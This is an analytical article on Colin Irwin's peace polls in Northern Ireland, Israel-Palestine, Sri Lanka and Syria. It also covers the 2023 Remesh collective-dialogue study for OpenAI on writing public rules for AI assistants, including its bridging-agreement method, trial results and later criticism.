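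The headline finding of OneVoice (2009) was that 78% of Israelis and 74% of Palestinians would accept a two-state solution, meaning they rated it at least tolerable on the five-point scale. The full Israeli figures, in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Opinion Regarding Peace with the Palestinians*, show less enthusiasm, with 45% calling it essential or desirable and another 33% calling it acceptable or tolerable.

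Israelis and Palestinians gave low priority to each other's main concerns. Freedom from occupation was a very significant issue for 94% of Palestinians, who ranked it first, and for 30% of Israelis, who ranked it fifteenth. Stopping attacks on civilians was very significant for 90% of Israelis, who ranked it first, but Palestinians ranked it nineteenth out of 21.

Agreement also largely disappeared once the questions turned to what a two-state settlement would contain:

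| Issue | Palestinians | Israelis |
|---|---|---|
| Right of return and compensation for refugees | 87% essential | 77% unacceptable |
| Full Israeli withdrawal to the 1967 line | 78% essential | 60% unacceptable |

PeaceWorks' *OneVoice Poll Results Gather Enormous Media Coverage* (2009) reports that each side's favourite option for Jerusalem was to have the whole city, with 95% support among Palestinians and 56% among Israelis. OneVoice acknowledged that no single proposal on refugees or settlements had a majority on both sides. The general idea of two states passed the test that Irwin had used in Belfast, but the terms that mattered most did not.

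The refugee and withdrawal figures come from the poll's sharpest critic, Abunimah (2009), a Palestinian-American advocate of a single state. In *Manufacturing consent for apartheid*, he objects that the method treats the two sides as equals when one occupies the other's land. He argues that refugees' right of return is a matter of international law, but that the poll dropped it from the search for a compromise because most Israelis disliked it. In his view, this gives people who violate rights a veto over their victims' claims.

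Irwin's experience in Belfast partly answers Abunimah's objection. He writes in OpenGlobalRights that Protestants were indifferent to "human rights" in general but supported them as strongly as Catholics did once the questions named specific rights. The refugee question was also specific, but Israelis still rejected it. The stronger side can refuse a settlement whether or not anyone polls it, and a negotiator needs to know which terms it will refuse. Abunimah's objection is strongest against calling the remaining terms a consensus.

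He also found that the poll broke Irwin's own rules. The researchers asked Palestinians, but not Israelis, about one joint state with equal citizenship, and 53% of Palestinians found it at least tolerable. OneVoice's press release omitted this result, although the full report was available to download. Abunimah compares the poll with a larger survey by Fafo, a Norwegian research institute, in which only 35% of Palestinians supported two states. Fafo reported which solution people supported, rather than which they would tolerate, so its figure and OneVoice's 74% could both be right. But the gap shows how much of the headline figure depended on people who would have preferred something else.

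OneVoice timed publication of the results for the new governments in Washington and Jerusalem. President Obama had made Mitchell his envoy to the Middle East, and in June 2009 Irwin and the two local pollsters presented them in Washington, at an event listed in the Wilson Center's *The Two-State Majority* (2009). The dispute that year was over Israeli settlements. Irwin says Netanyahu resisted pressure for a settlement freeze by using "partisan polls", which surveyed only Israelis and covered only the freeze. Irwin asked about a freeze together with an end to Palestinian rocket fire, and 77% of Israelis could at least tolerate a freeze. The same share of Palestinians could tolerate an end to the rockets. He believes Mitchell would have seized on such a result in Belfast, but the Israeli government had no interest in it, and Mitchell resigned after about two years.

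### Sri Lanka, 2008–2010

In Sri Lanka, Irwin worked with the All Party Representative Committee (APRC), which was drafting proposals for a new constitution. The government was at war with the Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam (LTTE), who wanted a separate state for the Tamil minority. Between March and May 2008, Social Indicator, a polling organisation in Colombo, interviewed 1,700 people across the country, except in the Northern Province, where it could not operate. Academics in Jaffna, a northern city, asked 200 people the same questions in June.

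Irwin (2008) found that 95% of Sri Lanka's Sinhala majority called two states unacceptable, and 83% of the Jaffna sample said the same of a unitary state. But only 7% of the northern Tamils and 31% of the Sinhala found "enhanced devolution", which would have given autonomous provinces significant powers, unacceptable. Irwin thought the prospects for a negotiated peace were "very good indeed" if the extremists could be kept to the margins.

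He supported this by comparison with the Belfast Agreement, writing that 52% of Protestants had opposed it in a similar poll just beforehand. The figure is hard to reconcile with his March 1998 poll, in which 74% of Protestants said they would vote Yes, so it probably comes from an earlier one.

In 2008, three-quarters of the Sinhala also thought it essential or desirable to defeat the LTTE by military means alone, which was a better guide to what happened next. The government had formally withdrawn from the ceasefire that January, as Verité Research's *APRC A Primer for Constitutional Consensus* (2025) recounts, and it destroyed the LTTE in May 2009.

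The polling continued after the victory. Irwin (2010), in *'War and Peace' and the APRC Proposals*, reports that Sinhala support for the committee's preliminary proposals had risen, making them equally acceptable to all the main communities. The committee handed its final report to President Mahinda Rajapaksa in August 2010, but his government no longer needed a deal and did not enact it. Seven months earlier, the International Crisis Group's *Sri Lanka* (2010) had concluded that Rajapaksa's post-war policies were deepening Tamil grievances.

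### Why no settlements followed

Irwin mostly blames leaders. He told Sanity Check that in more than nine polls out of ten the public is more willing to compromise than its politicians, some of whom he calls "ethnic entrepreneurs" because they exploit group identity for their own ends. He adds that there is "no money in peace", because governments at war pay pollsters well and hardly anyone pays for a peace poll. On Syria, he writes in OpenGlobalRights that foreign governments spent heavily on private polling for their own purposes, while the regime and the opposition each wanted peace only on their own terms. In *Syria Peace Polls*, he argues that Syrians could have reached an agreement if their views had come before the interests of regional and global powers.

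This is partly true, especially in Syria. But in Sri Lanka most Sinhala wanted the military victory that their government pursued, and most Israelis rejected the right of return, as their leaders did. Public opinion also depends more on leaders than the idea of a silent moderate majority suggests. Stokke and Peiris argue that ethnic polarisation and politicisation were the main influences on what Sri Lankans thought about peace between 2002 and 2009. Irwin's own 2010 poll used four versions of the questionnaire to test whether endorsements from the president, religious leaders or political leaders would change support for the proposals, and he found that all of them could. So leaders may be able to create much of the support for a deal they want, or help produce the opposition they cite when they don't want one.

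The biggest difference from Northern Ireland is that most of these polls took place without active negotiations. In Belfast, the parties had won seats at the Talks, agreed the questions and had to decide whether to sign an agreement. In 2009 Israeli and Palestinian leaders had no agreement to sign, and the questionnaire was based on interviews with political and civic figures on each side. This committed the two sides less than having party negotiators approve every question. Israel's incoming leader had taken no part. Active negotiations are not enough to secure a settlement either. Cyprus had UN-led talks during the polls of 2016 and 2017, but they collapsed in July 2017.

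A peace poll also depends on respondents being free to tell a stranger that they reject their government's position, and on newspapers being free to print the results. Neither was realistic in much of wartime Syria. The Jaffna interviews are more encouraging, because 53% of respondents were willing to call a separate Tamil state essential or desirable during the war there. But there were only 200 interviews, all in and around Jaffna, so they are weak evidence about the whole north.

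Kemp, who was sympathetic to the method, noted that governments like to control negotiations and don't welcome pollsters who want to shape opinion as well as measure it. He also pointed out that negotiators sometimes find common ground before their people are ready for it and then have to lead public opinion. Irwin had suggested that more attention to peace polls might have resolved the conflicts in Cyprus or Sri Lanka. Kemp thought this might be true but was hard to prove.

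### *The People's Peace* and the world peace poll

Irwin collected this work in *The People's Peace* (2012). Its central argument is that statesmen could make peace when states fought each other, but wars now divide peoples, so the peoples themselves have to help make peace. In its description of the latest edition, Irwin (2025), the publisher acknowledges that "the ultimate goal of peace, all too frequently, has not been achieved". The publisher also mentions his work with the UN in Yemen, Libya and Bolivia, where he helped develop AI that could analyse opinion in real time.

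His remedy is to poll the whole world regularly. The 2025 edition would attach the questions to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, which governments have already accepted, so that asking about conflict would become a routine part of diplomacy. He has also been developing a "People's Peace Index" based on people's perceptions. He told Sanity Check that a good global sample would cost about $1 million, far less than a war, but that he did not know who would pay. Until someone does, he is willing to poll cheaply and challenge critics to fund a better sample. During the Brexit debate he spent about £100 on a Google survey about compromises that neither campaign wanted to test.

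Regular polling would address one weakness of the earlier work, which often measured opinion only once, but it would not make leaders pay attention to the results. Irwin gives the example of Ukraine, where polls before Russia's full-scale invasion showed that people would fight back. He supposes that the Russian generals either did not look at the polls or were too embarrassed to show them to Vladimir Putin.

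The war in Gaza led Irwin to revisit his 2008 meetings. In his 2024 article *Gaza war*, he argues that ceasefire talks were failing because neither side could trust a ceasefire to last. He writes that governments can defeat an insurgency by force, by addressing its grievances, or by doing both, and that Britain succeeded in Northern Ireland by doing both. Israel, he argues, was using force without a peace process, so the grievance remained and the insurgency grew.

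The article includes Irwin's handwritten notes from a meeting with Hamas representatives in Ramallah on 3 December 2008. By his account, they were prepared to guarantee Israel's security and accept a Palestinian state within the 1967 borders, though they doubted that Israel would negotiate in good faith. He compares them with Sinn Féin, whose constitution barred it from sitting in a Northern Ireland assembly. Irwin's polling showed that Sinn Féin's voters wanted to be represented there, and the party changed its rules at a special conference. He is "certain" that Hamas would have made a similar change if offered a legitimate share of power.

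The notes are useful evidence that some Hamas representatives were willing to discuss terms, but one meeting cannot support that much certainty. Sinn Féin changed its constitution after years of contacts, an IRA ceasefire and a signed agreement, none of which had an equivalent in Ramallah. Irwin also reports that Mahdi Abdul-Hadi, the think-tank director who helped arrange the meeting, told him in May 2024 that there were now "two Hamas", a faction in Gaza and a political bureau in Qatar. Any new peace poll would need both of them and an Israeli government to agree to the questions.

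## The 2023 Remesh study on rules for AI assistants

Irwin's first work with AI was polling people in war zones. From 2020 the United Nations used Remesh to consult people in Yemen and Libya about their peace processes. According to the UN's own description of the work in IRCAI's *AI for Peacebuilding* (2021), up to 1,000 people could take part in each online dialogue in their own dialect, but women made up no more than 15% of participants in any of the five Libyan dialogues. In 2021 Irwin and three co-authors, including Andrew Konya, a physicist who co-founded Remesh, wrote a conference paper about the Libyan experience.

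OpenAI announced its "Democratic inputs to AI" programme in May 2023. According to OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), the company gave $100,000 grants to ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to test democratic ways of deciding how AI systems should behave. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) reports what one team did in three months. Konya built the AI tools. He, Irwin and Lisa Schirch, a professor of peace studies at the University of Notre Dame, designed and tested the process, and Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation advised them.

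OpenAI product manager Teddy Lee later called the group "Colin Irwin's team", but Konya was the lead author. Neither OpenAI nor Remesh has explained in its accounts of the project who invited Irwin. Noesi (2024), writing for Remesh in *The Future of Policy Making*, says only that the grant programme prompted the research. The partnership is unsurprising given Irwin and Konya's work on Libya.

The team borrowed the search for common ground from peace negotiations. It took the idea of informing people first from citizens' assemblies, in which a representative group studies an issue before making recommendations. Assemblies can take months to organise and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and the team wanted a collective dialogue to do a similar job in days.

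### From public answers to written rules

The process has five steps and starts with a question, such as how AI assistants should handle requests for medical advice. The team recruited 250 to 300 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the sample to match the census. In a collective dialogue on Remesh, participants read about AI assistants and the topic, answered open questions in their own words and voted on each other's answers. In a live dialogue, participants see after each question how many others agree with them, and the moderator can add questions as it runs.

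In the second step, software selected the answers with the highest bridging agreement, and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, turned them into draft rules, or clauses. GPT-4 also scored, from 0 to 1, how well an answer from the dialogue supported each clause, and the software multiplied this score by the answer's bridging agreement. For example, a clause on linking to reputable medical sources received 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48. GPT-4 typically produced 30 to 40 clauses, and the team picked 7 to 15 of them by hand.

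Experts then revised the draft. Doctors who read the medical policy pointed out that it told the AI to use "trusted sources" without defining them. They suggested a ranking, with medical societies' guidelines at the top and individual doctors' opinions at the bottom, and the team added it. Only 64% of the public later supported that clause, one of the lowest figures in the medical policy, although a nearly identical clause in the vaccine policy got 73%.

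In the fourth step, a second group of 250 to 300 people criticised the revised policy and gave reasons for and against it. The team edited the text again and collected the most widely shared reasons in a "citizens' statement". Finally, 1,000 people read the policy and the statement and voted on each clause and on the policy as a whole.

### Estimating the missing votes

Participants don't have time to vote on several hundred answers. If 300 people answer one question, a complete record of who agrees with which answer needs 90,000 votes (300 × 300). A whole trial collected nearly 100,000 votes across all its questions. Remesh therefore uses elicitation inference to estimate the missing votes.

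Its method combines a language model, which identifies answers with similar meanings, with a latent factor model, which finds patterns in the votes. If two people voted the same way on answers they both saw, the software predicts that they will agree about others too. It then uses the real and predicted votes to calculate how many people in each group agree with each answer.

Some of the results are hard to interpret. Remesh asked 273 people how an AI should handle vaccine questions on which doctors disagree. It estimated that 55% agreed with giving users all the available information and referring them to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and that 55% agreed with avoiding the subject altogether. Some people may have agreed with both. But statistical models often pull uncertain estimates towards the average, which would make unpopular answers look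 more acceptable than they are. The final results avoid this problem because the 1,000 people in the last step voted on the policy directly.

### Bridging agreement and sufficient consensus

Konya and colleagues define bridging agreement as follows, where a_ij is the share of group j that agrees with answer i and N is the number of groups:

b_i = min(a_i1, a_i2, …, a_iN)

In the invented example from Northern Ireland, 45% of Protestants and 90% of Catholics support the first option, so its bridging agreement is 45%. The second option has the support of 52% of Protestants and 55% of Catholics, so its bridging agreement is 52% and it ranks higher. It is also the only one of the two that passes the test of sufficient consensus. Under both rules, a large majority in one community cannot make up for weak support in the other.

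The paper compares bridging agreement to the philosopher John Rawls's principle of giving priority to whoever is worst off. The measure's definition resembles that of sufficient consensus, but sufficient consensus has a pass mark of 50% in each community, while bridging agreement only ranks the answers. Without the second option, the first could rank highest with 45%, even though most Protestants rejected it. Belfast respondents could also mark a proposal "Tolerable", whereas people on Remesh say only whether they agree.

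The groups also differ, because the American study's final evaluation compared 19 groups, defined by age, gender, religion, race, education or political party, instead of two communities in conflict. The people who disagree most about AI may not be concentrated in any one of these groups. OpenAI reports that in every session the team found a small number of people who thought it was wrong to stop an AI assistant from answering certain questions. If these people are spread across all 19 groups, bridging agreement does not protect them. As a remedy, the paper suggests letting software find groups of people who vote alike.

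The study differs from a peace poll mainly in that no opposing parties approved the questions. Irwin and the other facilitators chose the questions, background information, experts and clauses, and decided which criticisms to act on. They published their code and data, as Irwin's rules for peace polls require, but a critic of the results could still say the team had asked the wrong question.

Konya and colleagues acknowledge that bridging agreement ignores the size of each group and bases the score on the group that agrees least. They propose a more flexible measure that takes a weighted average of the groups' support. In one version, each group's weight is its share of the population, s_j, multiplied by e^(α(b_i − a_ij)). The number α controls how much extra influence the less supportive groups get.

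When α is 0, the measure is ordinary overall support, and the first Northern Ireland option wins by 65% to 53%. When α is 5, the second option wins by 53% to 49%. Someone has to choose α, and that choice can change which proposal wins.

### Three trials with the American public

The team ran the process three times, and each trial took about two weeks.

| Topic | People recruited | Recruitment cost | Overall support | Lowest support in any group |
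|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 1,500 | $12,000 | 75% | 70% |
| Wars and conflicts | 1,600 | $9,651 | 81% | 75% |
| Vaccines | 1,600 | $9,544 | 78% | 72% |

The costs cover only recruiting participants. Staff time, expert advice and software would add to them, so the difference in cost from a citizens' assembly is smaller than it looks.

Support for individual clauses ranged from 63% to 95%. In the policy on wars, 91% supported a clause barring the AI from generating text, images or videos that imitate credible news or statements by world leaders. The least popular clause required the AI to answer general medical questions with scientific information but no diagnosis or treatment advice.

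The team ran the medical trial first. At a demonstration day in September 2023, recorded in OpenAI's *Democratic Inputs to AI* (2023), the team said that support might have been high simply because the topic was not very contentious. It chose vaccines as a harder test. The vaccine policy won the support of 87% of Democrats, 76% of independents and 72% of Republicans, even though the subject deeply divides the parties.

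The policy covers how an AI should talk about vaccines, but not whether vaccination should be mandatory. Almost everyone (94%) agreed that the AI should suggest seeing a medical professional, but only 64% supported the clause on the more difficult question of what to do when there is no medical consensus. The paper acknowledges that the process has no direct way to handle issues that someone must decide even when people cannot agree.

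Each of the 19 groups had at least 100 members, and the margin of error for a group of 100 is about nine points. The lowest of 19 such figures will tend to be a little too low by chance, which probably makes the team's result look slightly worse than it is. The online samples may have had the opposite effect. OpenAI reports that some grant teams found people recruited online to be more optimistic about AI, and that the optimists were more supportive of how AI models behave. Matching a sample to the census does not correct for this or add people who are not online.

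The team also looked for signs that participants had changed their minds. Before and after the first two dialogues, it asked people whether the public had useful insights into how AI assistants should answer difficult questions, and the share who said yes rose every time. In the last dialogue, it asked people before and after they voted on the separate clauses whether they supported the policy, and support rose every time.

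Konya and colleagues call this "basic evidence" of deliberation, which seems fair. There was no comparison group, and people who have just spent time advising on AI may think better of public advice. The team planned for participants in the last dialogue to vote on the policy's clauses before voting on the whole policy, so the headline figures of 75% to 81% probably include the increase.

The check against human rights is weaker evidence. GPT-4 compared every clause with every article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and found no conflicts, but it classified between 73% and 87% of the pairs as unrelated, as expected for rules about citing sources. The team had no objective measure of whether a policy was good.

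The trials also did not test whether an AI assistant would follow the guidelines, or whether people would like its answers if it did. Public support for a general principle is weak evidence of what people would want in each case. Konya and colleagues admit that a policy ready for use would often need tighter definitions and more attention to unusual cases. Kevin Feng, a doctoral student on another of the grant teams, gave an example at an event recorded in OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* (2024). He said a rule to consider "both sides" of a political issue becomes unclear when a user asks about four Canadian parties. His team collected specific cases like this one to test and revise the rules.

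### Did OpenAI use the guidelines?

OpenAI does not mention adopting any of the three sets of guidelines in its reports on the programme. In January 2024 it announced a "Collective Alignment" team that would build a system for public input and run pilots with the grant teams' prototypes. At the April event, Lee said this work was under way. He credited Irwin, Konya and their colleagues with the idea that a policy should need a minimum level of support in every demographic group as well as a majority. This rule is closer to sufficient consensus than the paper's formula, because it sets a pass mark.

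By February 2025 OpenAI had run pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. That August, OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reported on a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world. The company compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. OpenAI had accepted the general idea of asking the public, but it wrote the rules first and kept the final decision. Perrigo (2024) had already asked, in *Inside OpenAI's Plan to Make AI More 'Democratic'*, whether public input would ever bind a company under competitive pressure.

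### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

Researchers soon used the method for peacemaking again, but Irwin was not a co-author. In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) describe dialogues they held between April and July 2024 with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups. About 138 peacebuilders took part, according to WAPOR's *Collecting Public Opinion During Conflict* (2026). Israeli Jews, Palestinian citizens of Israel, and Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza held separate dialogues, then a joint one.

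In some ways this was more like a peace poll than the American study was. People from all sides reviewed the draft questions until they found them acceptable. The organisers set a minimum level of bridging agreement instead of taking the highest-ranked answers. This prevented a larger delegation from outvoting a smaller one, which mattered because they expected the sides to send unequal numbers of people.

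They had also become more cautious about elicitation inference, because with many small groups, one mistaken estimate could eliminate a statement that both sides would have accepted. So they added a second way of finding common ground, taken from Community Notes, the system the social network X uses to add context to posts. This method measures the support a statement gets regardless of side separately from the support it gets from one side of a divide. A statement could go forward if it did well on either measure. GPT-4 then combined similar statements while trying to keep the participants' own words, experts reviewed the results, and the participants voted.

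The participants agreed on ten statements, five addressed to world leaders and five to people in the region, and at least 84% of those on each side supported every one. That is a high level of agreement during a war, but the participants already worked for peace, so negotiators cannot use the result to judge what the two publics would accept. Irwin's 2009 poll, which sampled both populations, found much less agreement on the terms of a settlement. The organisers present the project as a case study rather than research because they had few opportunities for controlled experiments.

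### Later criticism and Irwin's own views

By 2025 the UN had run more than 60 dialogues on Remesh, in countries including Iraq, Haiti and Bolivia. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* use Remesh and Prolific to regularly gather views on AI from around the world, a goal the 2023 team had named.

Researchers still know little about how bridging compares with other ways of choosing between opinions. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) notes that nobody had systematically tested whether bridging represents different views in proportion to their support, and that it usually lacks mathematical guarantees. Another team in OpenAI's programme had worked on such a guarantee. If a process selects five statements, for example, and a fifth of the participants would all support the same statement, they should not end up with five they dislike.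 Bridging does not guarantee this, because it favours statements that nobody minds much over those a minority cares about.

Other researchers want to automate more of the process. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had AI agents interview people and then argue on their behalf about how to divide an AI safety budget. Most of the 746 participants preferred to take part in the discussion themselves, although they liked having an agent better than giving their views to a single AI that decided alone. In separate simulations, agents instructed to write longer messages had more influence on the outcome. Remesh estimates people's votes, but these results are a reason for it to keep relying on people to write the answers.

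Irwin does not appear to have published anything as sole author about the risks of AI or how governments should regulate it. His papers with Konya are about using AI to consult people. He tried to speak at OpenAI's event in April 2024, but his microphone did not work. Irwin has complained that online polling is impersonal. The 2023 paper, which he co-wrote, lists impersonal interaction as a limitation but defends it as a deliberate choice that reduces bias.
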